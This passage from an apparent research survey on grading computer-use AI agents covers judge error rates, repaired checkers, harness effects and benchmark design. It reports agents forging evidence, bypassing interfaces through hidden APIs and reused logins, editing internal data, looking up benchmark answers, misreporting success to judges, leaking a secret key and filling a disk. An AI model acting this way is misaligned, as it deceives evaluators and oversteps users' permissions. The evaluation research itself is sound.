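If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects a reported score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, but the same arithmetic applies to scripts. Let θ be the true success rate and *p* the reported one. Let *q*₁ be the share of real successes that the grader passes, and *q*₀ the share of real failures that it fails. Reported passes consist of the successes that the grader recognised and the failures that it let through. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, this means that

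*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If a hypothetical grader passes 90% of good work (*q*₁ = 0.90) and fails 85% of bad work (*q*₀ = 0.85), the denominator is 0.75.

| Reported score | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75 | 20% |
| 60% | (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.75 | 60% |
| 80% | (0.80 − 0.15) / 0.75 | 87% |

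The score in the middle row is correct even though 12% of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because the false passes and false fails cancel out. The same grader overstates the weak agent's score and understates the strong agent's, so agents look more alike than they are. An audit that found only the false fails in the middle row would raise the score from 60% to 66%, making it less accurate.

This could affect Gan and colleagues' best result, which rose from 51 passes to 63 after people reviewed the runs marked as fails. If the evaluator also passed 5% of the runs that truly failed (an assumed rate), about five of the original 51 passes would be false. The true score would then be about 35%, between the evaluator's 30.9% and the audit's 38.2%.

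*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the formula. It becomes unstable when *q*₀ + *q*₁ is close to 1, as it is for a grader that guesses at random. Researchers who reuse one pair of error rates for several agents must also assume that the grader errs equally often on all of them. That assumption is doubtful for computer-use agents. GPT-5.5 forged evidence more often than Claude Opus 4.7 on WeaveBench, so an outcome-only grader probably passes more of GPT-5.5's bad work. It is safest to have people label a sample of passes and fails from each agent.

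### Models as judges

A model used as a grader can accept valid solutions that a script's author did not foresee, and it can check a trajectory for signs of cheating. Whether using one reduces errors depends on the model.

On web tasks, Xue and colleagues compared several graders with human verdicts on the 1,302 runs in AgentRewardBench. The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers gave agents success rates that differed from the human ones by 9.8 points on average. With WebJudge, the team's own method, GPT-4o reduced the gap to 5.9 points. When o4-mini passed a run, it was about as reliable as the rules, but it failed too many successful runs, so its success rates were further from the human ones. A grader with a small gap can still misjudge many runs, because its false passes and false fails can cancel out in the success rate.

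*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the two errors separately. The researchers collected 1,019 runs on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested 27 models as judges. Each judge saw the last five screenshots along with the agent's reasoning and actions, but had no tools for inspecting files. A "hard" subset of 284 runs consists mostly of cases the labellers disagreed on.

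| Judge | Good work passed | Bad work failed | Good work passed, hard subset | Bad work failed, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Most of the judges were too lenient. Passing an unfinished task accounted for two thirds of all errors and was every judge's most common mistake. An agent that completes 20% of its tasks would score 44% with GPT-4o's error rates on the full set and 27% with Claude Opus 4.8's. On the hard subset, the correction formula could not reliably correct GPT-4o's scores. The formula's denominator would be only 0.079, so an error of one percentage point in the reported score would move the corrected score by almost 13 percentage points.

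The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of what it did. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the number or choice of screenshots hardly affected accuracy. An agent that confidently reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots don't support the claim. This result is compatible with Dong and colleagues' finding that screenshots matter, because they removed all the screenshots, while Sun and colleagues always left at least one.

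A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. Running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts. These changes can average out over many tasks, but the verdict on any single run remains unreliable.

Training reduced the leniency but again made the opposite error more common. Sun and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 judgements that stronger models had agreed on, then trained it further on false successes. The share of bad work it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of good work it passed fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. The tradeoff was worthwhile, since overall accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%.

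Sun and colleagues also compared the judges with the checkers built into existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checkers on close to 90% of verdicts on AndroidWorld, but on only about three quarters of verdicts on desktop tasks. The researchers attribute the desktop gap to the judges' leniency. Some of the gap must come from the checkers, though, since Dong and colleagues found that 14% of OSWorld's fail verdicts were checker errors.

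These error rates do not apply directly to WeaveBench's judge, which can open the files and look for more evidence. The rates also depend on what counts as success. For example, Sun and colleagues' labellers failed a run in which the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. Most outcome-only graders would pass that run.

### Repaired checkers

*WebArena Verified* still uses scripts but is designed to reduce both false passes and false fails. It compares answers according to their type, so a harmless difference in format need not cause a fail. For tasks that change a website, the checker verifies the data behind the site. According to its documentation, having agents put each answer in a separate field reduces false fails caused by misread text. Agents must also name the operation, which is meant to reduce false passes.

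A repaired checker gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same evidence, unlike the model judges in Sun and colleagues' tests, but that verdict can still be wrong. The network checks probably cause false fails for agents that don't use the browser. An agent that changes a site through its programming interface leaves none of the browser traffic that these checks look for, even if the site ends up in the right state. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* therefore graded such an agent on its answers and the state of the site. For the browser agent in the same comparison, it also accepted valid network traffic as evidence of success.

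Even with a good checker, tasks can also fail because the environment is broken. *Web$hell* (2026) excluded 23 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks in October 2026 because the copy of Wikipedia they needed was no longer available to download. Including them would have lowered every agent's score by up to 2.8 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Scoring subgoals

Another approach is to grade the steps towards the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. People labelled every step of a set of recorded runs with the subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The labelling took more than 5,000 hours of work.

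The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal had been completed, compared with 95.6% for a second person working independently. The judge was much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, it scored 61.9 and people scored 91.6. It tended to label impossible subgoals as feasible. The benchmark avoids most of this problem by using human labels to decide which subgoals count.

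Agreement on single subgoals is weaker evidence that the main score is accurate, because that score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals right in only about 58% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, and many would not change the verdict on the whole task, so that verdict should be right more often than 58% of the time. But the task-level test in *OSWorld-Pro* compares the average share of subgoals completed, on which the judge was within 7 points of the human labels, and does not check the all-or-nothing verdict.

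Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more feasible subgoals than Claude Opus 5 (93.1% to 85.6%), but Claude Opus 5 completed slightly more whole tasks (75.7% to 74.8%). GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in both cases. Its grades put four Claude models above itself on whole tasks, which is some evidence against favouritism, though it could still have graded its own work too generously.

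Subgoals show where a run went wrong and make it harder to pass with a forged final file. But they could also bring back the problem of strict checks, because each subgoal names an application. A judge might fail an agent that skipped a subgoal by legitimately using another program.

### Human votes

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses human judgment instead of checkers. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop and writes a task, and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, picks the better one or declares a tie, and marks whether each completed the task. The published ranking uses 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

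To test the labels, the researchers had three people independently judge 100 of the runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.78 on whether the agent had succeeded and 0.72 on which agent was better. People therefore agree fairly well, but not well enough to rely on one person's verdict as the correct label.

The votes produced a different ranking from OSWorld's. CoAct-1, an agent that combines screen actions with code, scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, well above Claude Sonnet 4. In the arena, users judged CoAct-1 successful in 41.8% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52.0%. In Elo ratings calculated from the votes, Claude Sonnet 4 leads CoAct-1 by 124 points, so it should win about two thirds of their contests.

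This reversal doesn't prove that OSWorld's checkers are wrong, because arena users write their own tasks, which are often vague, and CoAct-1 received only 110 votes. The recordings may also disadvantage agents that write code. Some of CoAct-1's errors happened in tools that the recording did not show, so users could see that something had failed but not why. Voters might also miss an agent forging a file in the background, because the recording might not show it.

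Users' votes also depend on more than whether the agent succeeded. Correctness was the strongest influence, but users sometimes preferred an agent that failed after making sensible progress or trying to correct its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none. These preferences matter for a product, but they mean that an agent with a higher Elo rating does not necessarily complete a larger share of tasks.

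## Failures that come from acting through a live interface

A computer keeps changing while an agent works on it. Pop-ups move, messages arrive, programs show old versions of files, and websites stop responding. A test with fixed inputs, such as asking a model where to click in a saved screenshot, cannot measure how an agent handles these changes. A live test can, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify. The model may have made a bad decision, the harness may have been too slow to carry out a good one, or the environment may have been faulty.

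### A pop-up that moves

Most screen agents observe, think and act in a loop, and they see nothing between screenshots. This rarely matters when the screen stays still until the agent acts, but in six of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, the screen keeps changing while the agent thinks.

In one of these tasks, a user wants the agent to open a hotel's booking page and select the Deluxe Suite. A promotional pop-up covers part of the search results and drifts around the screen. *OSWORLD 2.0* shows three successive screenshots from a failing run, with the pop-up at the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right. Each time, the agent found the Close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked.

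The paper calls this a structural limit of agents that work from screenshots, which no amount of extra reasoning can overcome. More reasoning may even make it worse, because the pop-up moves further during the delay. But the limit isn't absolute, since Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. A failure on this task mainly reflects the combined speed of the model and harness, and is only weak evidence that the model misread the page.

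Agents misread the screen more often than WeaveBench's figure of under 4% of failures suggests, because that figure counts only main causes. In OSWorld 2.0, annotators marked every problem they saw, including those that did not decide the outcome, and found some trouble with reading or using the screen in 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and 20% of GPT-5.5's.

### Instructions that change during the task

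Ten OSWorld 2.0 tasks change what the user needs while the agent is working. In the purchase-order task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a form according to rules a manager has posted in a team chat. As the agent reads the requests, notifications of new messages appear. One message makes an exception for a camera the manager had refused. Another corrects two errors, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changing the approved supplier. Each message can invalidate rows the agent has already filled in.

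MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections. But it changed a row it should have left alone and, like Claude Opus 4.7, missed an approval that arrived late.

These failures are more clearly the agent's fault than the missed clicks are. The messages stay in the chat, so a slow agent can still reread them before it finishes. It is harder to go back and fix decisions that were right when the agent made them. Agents do little of this kind of work, and recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of activity for every model the paper analysed.

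The paper lists changing conditions among the agents' weakest areas, but the scores are mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks with changing conditions, more than twice their completion rate on the whole benchmark, while their partial scores were slightly below their averages. Ten tasks are too few to establish whether agents are weaker under these conditions.

### A correct file and an old window

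An agent with two views of the same document also has to decide which one to believe. In a WeaveBench task that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 had to convert a Word document and check the result in LibreOffice Writer. It unpacked the file, edited the text and repacked it. The edit worked, but Writer still showed the old text because it was displaying a copy from before the change.

The agent concluded that its edit had failed, so it repeated the procedure and overwrote the correct file with an outdated version. The run scored 0.21.

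This test measures the agent's ability, because windows with out-of-date content are an ordinary part of using a computer. Desktop programs often don't notice when something else changes a file they have open. The agent could have reloaded the document or read the file on disk before changing it again. Li and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures across 13 models to conflicts of this kind. They argue that only a test with both a graphical interface and a command line can reveal them, although two browser tabs can get out of sync in much the same way.

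Agents also make the opposite mistake of repeating an action that has no effect. One agent found that a dialog box in Wireshark, the network-traffic program, did not respond, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. An earlier study of two OSWorld agents by Abhyankar and colleagues found that such loops took up 66% of the steps in failed runs of 50 steps or more. Dong and colleagues sorted the 122 genuine failures in their audit by cause and found that poor planning and failure to check results were much more common than bad clicks.

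### Did the run meet the difficulty?

GPT-5.5 got full marks on the hotel task without dealing with the moving pop-up. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and some unresponsive buttons, it read the website's code and found the internal request that opens the checkout. It sent that request directly, using the browser's logged-in session, and then typed in the checkout page's address.

*OSWORLD 2.0* separates such cases from real successes by labeling each run, for each difficulty, as "Handled", "Blocked" (the agent failed because of the difficulty) or "Untested" (the agent never really faced it).

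| Run | Difficulty | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, hotel booking | Moving pop-up | Handled | Got past it and reached the checkout |
| Claude Opus 4.7, visa form | Missing evidence | Handled | Noticed that the applicant had shown $12,000 of a required $18,000, and asked the user |
| MiniMax M3, purchase orders | Messages during the task | Blocked | Applied only some of the corrections |
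| GPT-5.5, puzzle | Precise dragging | Blocked | Tried repeatedly but could not finish the level |
| GPT-5.5, browser game | Fast-changing screen | Untested | Wrote a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys |

The labels can also be more favourable to the agent than the score is. The visa run lost points because of a fault in the checker, although the agent had handled the missing evidence.

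Without the labels, the scores on the six tasks with changing screens would misleadingly suggest that GPT-5.5 is especially good at handling fast-changing screens. It completed three of the six (50%), compared with 13% of the whole benchmark. But one of the three was the hotel booking and another was apparently the browser game, and the agent avoided the difficulty in both.

The browser game also shows how a harness can limit what a task measures. The player must jump over a stream of obstacles, but OSWorld 2.0's harness waits three seconds after every action. An agent that pressed one key at a time could hardly play, however well it understood the screen.

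A sensible success rate for a difficulty would be the number of Handled runs divided by the total number of Handled and Blocked runs, with the number of Untested runs reported beside it. This rate would still depend on judgement, because annotators have to decide which workarounds are reasonable.

### The same model in different harnesses

Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on all 114 WeaveBench tasks in four harnesses, each with the same screen-control plugin added.

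| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (made by Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (made by OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 47 tasks in Claude Code and 15 in Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 passed more tasks in Codex CLI than in Claude Code. In web development, each model passed just over half the tasks in its own company's harness. In the other company's harness, Claude Opus 4.7 passed one and GPT-5.5 passed none.

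Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 points higher than GPT-5.5 in Claude Code but 22 points lower in Codex CLI. In the two independent harnesses, the models were within four points of each other. The scores therefore reflect the model and harness together. A fair comparison of models needs either a harness that favours neither or the best harness for each.

Li and colleagues suggest that each model works best with certain tool formats, prompts and ways of organising the loop. That is plausible, but they did not change these one at a time. The pass mark of 0.8 also exaggerates the difference between Claude Code and Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.7's average score fell less sharply than its pass rate, from 0.53 in Claude Code to 0.38 in Codex CLI.

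A harness can also add supervision. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a written record of the task and chooses the next piece of work, but cannot use the computer. An executor does that piece, with no memory of earlier steps except what is in the record. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager marks the work as complete only if the auditor confirms it. The cycle can repeat up to 25 times, so under the time limits for each role, a single task could take almost 17 hours.

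This arrangement suits the failures described above because a fresh executor is less likely to get stuck on an old plan, and the auditor checks the file instead of trusting the executor's report. In the Wireshark task, the new harness recorded that the dialog had stalled and sent later executors to collect the missing evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

Across benchmarks, the gains for Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, were large.

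| Benchmark | Ordinary harness | LongHorizon-Harness | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | Nothing reported |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | Nothing reported |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | 2.8% | 8.3% | Direct access to a shell |

The first two rows are good evidence that the harness helped, since both runs used the same model and kept Claude Code to do the work. On OSWorld 2.0, the ordinary agent sent only mouse and keyboard actions, while the new harness could also hand work to an executor with a shell. The rise from 3 to 9 completed tasks therefore combines the effects of better supervision and a second interface. The same applies to Claude Opus 4.7, which went from 7 to 12 completed tasks on a subset of 34.

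The paper also compares its 80.7% on WeaveBench with the best official result, 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. This comparison is unreliable because Ma and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights on the virtual machine, while the official runs used an ordinary account. Of the 17 game tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in plain Claude Code passed four in the official runs, while seven of its scores reached the pass mark in Ma and colleagues' runs. Either chance or the extra rights could explain the difference.

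### What a step is worth

The same step budget can give some agents a better chance than others, because the amount of work in a step varies widely. In OSWorld 2.0, some agents send one action per step, while others send a batch, such as clicking a box, typing a name and pressing Enter, before looking at the screen again. The following results all come from runs limited to 500 steps.

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Actions per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
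|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 103 | 482 | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 191 | 191 | $76 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 161 | 597 | $34 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 318 | 318 | $36 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 95 | 150 | $26 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 327 | 327 | $2 | $52 |

When it sent actions in batches, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 597 actions per task, more than the step limit would allow an agent that sends one at a time. It also completed four or five more tasks than it did without batches, perhaps partly because the limit no longer stopped it. Annotators judged that running out of steps or time had seriously limited 24% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, but only 1% of runs by GPT-5.5, which always sends batches. For some agents, then, the step limit partly measures how the harness batches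 their actions.

When an agent batches actions on a live screen, it chooses the later ones from a screenshot taken before the first, so an unexpected dialog box can make the remaining actions go wrong. But batching also leaves less time for the screen to change, because the agent stops to look and think less often.

The last column, calculated from the paper's averages, is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, but each success cost nearly twice as much as one from Claude Opus 4.7 with batches. MiniMax M3's successes were cheap, but it had only five, and spending more on the same model would not necessarily produce others. At $72 a task, one full run of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark costs about $7,800, which is a strong reason not to repeat runs, even though a difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance.

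Supervision can also raise or lower token use. Ma and colleagues' harness made Qwen 3.7-Plus produce 3.6 times as much text per task on OSWorld 2.0, but on Terminal-Bench it used 24% fewer tokens in total than the ordinary harness. On the WeaveBench game tasks, it tripled Qwen's token use and cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer attempts to pass the audit.

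### Where the time goes

A correct result may be of little use if it takes too long. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, a leading open-source agent of early 2025, on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a typical user less than 30 seconds.

Across applications, calls to the large model for planning and for checking the previous step took 75% to 94% of the total time, while screenshots and actions took only a few percent. Each call included the history of all earlier steps, so the prompts grew, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. An agent that takes twice as many steps as necessary can therefore take more than twice as long.

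How the agent observes the screen also adds delay. Generating the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen, took 3 to 26 seconds, and including it made every prompt longer. But the tree sometimes saved steps. On one task in the image editor GIMP, the agent needed 49 steps with screenshots alone and 17 with the tree added.

A success rate hides all this, so Abhyankar and colleagues proposed a score that also counts wasted steps. In the version they presented in 2026, it is

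WES = average(*r* × *h* / *a*) × (1 − *f* / *S*).

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *h* is the number of steps a person needs, and *a* is the number the agent took. *f* is the average number of steps in failed runs, and *S* is the step limit. A success in 20 steps on a task that needs 10 counts as half a success, and the second factor penalises agents that fail slowly. Abhyankar and colleagues report that Agent S2's score on OSWorld fell from 41.4% to 15.6% on this measure, and to 9.6% when they compared the agent with a person who grouped all the actions possible from one view of the screen.

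These scores measure the agent and its harness together, since the harness determines how much history each prompt contains and whether the model can send actions in batches. The timings are from 2025, and current models may be much faster. But a loop that sends a growing history to a large model at every step still has the same source of delay.

### Completion by length of task

Two people estimated how long each OSWorld 2.0 task would take a skilled user, and *OSWORLD 2.0* reports results for five ranges of estimated time. These results use binary scores.

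| Model | Under 45 min | 45–90 min | 90–137 min | 137–163 min | 163 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

The decline is clear overall, but the figures for individual ranges are imprecise. The longest range has 17 tasks, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 17 about one time in six. The results are from June 2026. By September, newer models had partial scores above 70% on versions of this benchmark, compared with about 50% for the two best models here, so the zeros may no longer hold.

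The all-or-nothing rule accounts for some of the decline. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 25% of tasks with 27 checkpoints but only 6% of tasks with 54. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, which suggests that agents completed much of the work but rarely all of it.

Tasks that are quick for people can still be hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, meaning the five models tested had an average partial score below 0.3. Only 11% were easy, with an average above 0.7. The paper attributes this to tasks such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video, which people do without much thought. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that success on software tasks depends mainly on how long they take people. That relationship evidently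 holds only partly for work on a live screen.

### Changing websites and answers found online

When an agent is tested on the public web, its score also depends on the condition of other people's websites. In one AssistantBench task that Dong and colleagues examined, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Such obstacles, like the page changes that broke some of OSWorld's Chrome tasks, can make an agent score lower on a later date even if the agent hasn't changed.

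OSWorld 2.0 avoids much of this by using its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a travel agency. Most of the copies have new names, partly so that an agent that closes a tab will not go to the real Gmail. The copies do not change on their own. Each official release fixes the versions of the tasks, websites and software, and scores from different releases are not comparable.

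A controlled environment can still go wrong. In a video-editing task, an agent followed a link to a tutorial on the benchmark's own video site and got the message "Video not found". In 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model, annotators noted a possible mismatch between what the agent saw or intended and what the environment or checker recorded. This label covers expired sessions, missing files and unexpected resets, and it doesn't mean the verdict was wrong. But possible mismatches were common enough that it would be a mistake to attribute every lost point to the agent.

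Internet access also lets an agent find the benchmark's instructions, its reference answers or a near copy of the task while it works. Dong and colleagues call this search-time contamination. Unlike contamination during training, it can occur even if the model had not seen the answer before the test began.

The right protection depends on what the test should measure. For tests on a closed set of websites, Dong and colleagues recommend blocking all outside addresses not on an approved list. For tests on the live web, where searching is part of the job, they suggest dating the tasks and the correct answers instead. Inside a company, answers can leak through the document index that the agent searches, or through logs from earlier tests that developers reuse for training.

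Agents on OSWorld 2.0 could still look up solutions, because they can browse the open web and the team has published the tasks along with recordings of earlier runs. Terminal-Bench's maintainers and Kouremetis both found agents doing this elsewhere. How often it happens on desktop benchmarks is unknown.

### Damage that the score misses

An agent can complete every checkpoint and still do harm. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It printed a file containing passwords and keys and remarked that they were "not relevant". It later saw a secret key written into the program. It uploaded the program with the key still in it, and the run received a full score of 1.0.

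The designers had planted a fake key, and a separate check caught the leak by searching the uploaded files for it. *OSWORLD 2.0* adds such checks to some of its tasks, covering eight kinds of harm, including damaged documents, a full disk, unsafe programs left running and weakened security settings. In an audio task, an agent saw that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained and still downloaded 372 megabytes of files, which filled the disk and could have crashed the machine.

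These side effects reflect the agent's judgement more than its skill, and a stronger agent doesn't necessarily cause fewer. While bypassing the visible interface, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the system itself in 35 of the 108 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6.

Planned checks find only the harm that designers expect. In one run, GPT-5.5 was asked to add a spinning logo to a presentation. It repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and dismissed the recovery warnings, but still scored 0.75. A check of the presentation file might find nothing wrong, but the force-quit command closes every LibreOffice window, including any other documents the user has open.

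## How newer environments are built to close shortcuts

Benchmark designers can block many shortcuts in advance through the tasks they choose, the computers they set up and the results they check. WeaveBench, OSWorld 2.0 and OpenComputer each do this differently. Nearly every safeguard makes a benchmark more expensive, narrower or less natural, and the designers have measured the effects of only a few.

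### Tasks that need both interfaces

Li and colleagues admit a task to WeaveBench only if it meets three conditions. The agent must use the screen and also change something through commands or code. An expert's solution must switch between the two more than once. The task must also involve several applications and require the agent to carry information between them. The first condition is meant to prevent interface bypasses, because a script cannot finish a task if part of the work exists only on the screen.

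To check this condition, they listed 19 operations. They tied 11 to the command line and eight to the screen, and gave a reason for each.

| Group | Channel | Operations | Example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system signals | Command line | 4 | Trace a program's requests to the system | The information comes from the core of the operating system |
| Network and database internals | Command line | 3 | Read a web server's full reply | The page shows only part of it |
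| File structure | Command line | 4 | Produce a patch, a text file of code changes | No graphical editor saves one as its main format |
| What the screen shows | Screen | 3 | Find an emoji that displays wrongly | The fault appears only when the program draws it |
| Real input events | Screen | 3 | Move the pointer past a CAPTCHA | The site rejects artificial movements |
| Continuous control | Screen | 2 | Play a rhythm game | Each action depends on the latest image |

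In one task, the agent has to find out why a 280-line web server written in C crashes. The agent can run commands to get the crash record and a trace of the program's system calls, and use a graphical debugger to see the source code, call stack and memory side by side.

WeaveBench requires a structured data file and a screenshot as output, which accounts for two of the 19 operations. In 11 of the 114 tasks, the agent needs no other operation on the list. These tasks require the screen only because the designers asked for a screenshot, so an agent that forges the screenshot can avoid the screen altogether. There may be more such tasks, because the group of 11 excludes any task that needs another operation, even one on the command-line side. Only 50 tasks need at least two operations from each side.

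Some of the reasons on the list are also overstated. Graphical debuggers can match an address in a crashed program to a line of source code, although this is listed as something only command-line tools can do. A script can recalculate a LibreOffice spreadsheet, although this is listed as requiring the screen. The single-channel runs, in which no model passed more than 3.5% of tasks, are better evidence that the selection worked, despite the problem with overflowing screenshots.

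Selecting tasks this way takes a lot of work. Experts found and packaged each task, an independent reviewer checked it, and at least three pilot agents tried it. Tasks that need both interfaces are also an unusual sample of computer work, although 91 of the 114 come from public posts where users described the problem.

### Copies of websites

OSWorld 2.0's 31 copied websites make its web tasks repeatable. Before a run, a setup program gives each site a structured text file with its starting data, such as the emails in a mailbox or the payments in a bank account. The site stores the agent's changes and uploads under an identifier kept in a browser cookie, so several agents can use the same site without affecting each other. After the run, the grading program reads the final data and uploads from the site.

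This arrangement prevents the false failures that occur when a live site changes its layout. It also makes some forgeries harder. If the task is to submit a form, the grader can check the site's records for it, so a drawn picture of a confirmation page would not pass.

However, storing a site's data in a form that is easy for the grader to check may also make it easy for the agent to read or change. Every copied site has a standard address for reading and changing its data, and a management page where task authors can view, edit and reset it. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes the agent as using only the pages an ordinary user sees, but doesn't mention any lock on the data address or the management page. In principle, an agent that found either one could read all the starting data or write the correct final data itself.

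Agents looked behind the software's user interface. This table shows in how many of the 108 tasks each model did so.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden data in the browser | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| Changed internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Acted through a hidden programming interface | 6 | 3 |
| Reused the login session to act | 7 | 5 |

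Real websites also send browsers more data than they display, so some of this could happen outside a test. But a copied site can have weaknesses that the original lacks. When GPT-5.5 bypassed the hotel site's buttons, it found an internal address containing `task052`, the task's number in the benchmark, which a real travel site would not have. *OSWORLD 2.0* acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit such weaknesses over time.

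Designers could make the copies safer by sending the browser only what the page needs, moving the management page to a network the agent cannot reach, and giving internal addresses neutral names. These measures would leave the sites just as repeatable, but nobody has measured how much they would change agents' scores.

The designers also made each user's records consistent with one another. In the benchmark's expense-claim task, the amounts on the receipts match the bank's records, and the employee number appears only in an earlier claim. An agent that skips the earlier claim has to leave the number out or invent it. This consistency also makes deliberate contradictions fair, because the agent can treat a mismatch as something to investigate rather than a mistake by the designers.

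Making such records is slow. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks and prepared the files, sites and checkers for them. The team also had a language model propose tasks, but its proposals often had unrealistic files or combined unrelated steps. The proposals also left shortcuts open because they didn't account for other valid solutions, so the team used them only as a source of ideas.

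### Missing and changing information

Six OSWorld 2.0 tasks test whether an agent that lacks a fact asks for it instead of inventing it. A simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts about the task.

People read the simulated user's answers in 20 prepared situations for each of 20 tasks and judged all of them reasonable. This is good evidence that the simulated user answers sensibly, but it doesn't show that an agent couldn't persuade it to reveal too much, or that the simulation feels natural. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for a new bank certificate and then questioned whether it was genuine. The file was in a hidden folder under a random name, and it had the same account number and deposit date as the old one. *OSWORLD 2.0* presents this as good judgement, which it was, but the folder and filename were probably by-products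 of how the test delivers files.

The ten tasks with mid-task messages block a different shortcut. A script that reads all the records at the start and fills in the form in one go will apply outdated rules. The messages are hard to time. If a message arrives after a fixed number of minutes, a fast agent may already have finished. Sending it when the agent reaches a certain point is fairer, but the environment then has to track the agent's progress. *OSWORLD 2.0* doesn't compare the same tasks with and without messages, so their effect on shortcuts is plausible but unmeasured.

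### Many checkpoints, tested from both sides

OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task, which makes it harder for an agent to pass by producing a file with only one or two of the right properties. Agents don't have to meet the checkpoints in a particular order, so they can pass using different methods.

The disadvantage is that every checkpoint is another chance to reject good work. Suppose each one wrongly fails a correct result 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a perfect run passes all 27 is

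0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76,

so about a quarter of perfect runs would count as incomplete. Partial scores would hardly change, since each perfect run would still get about 99% of the points.

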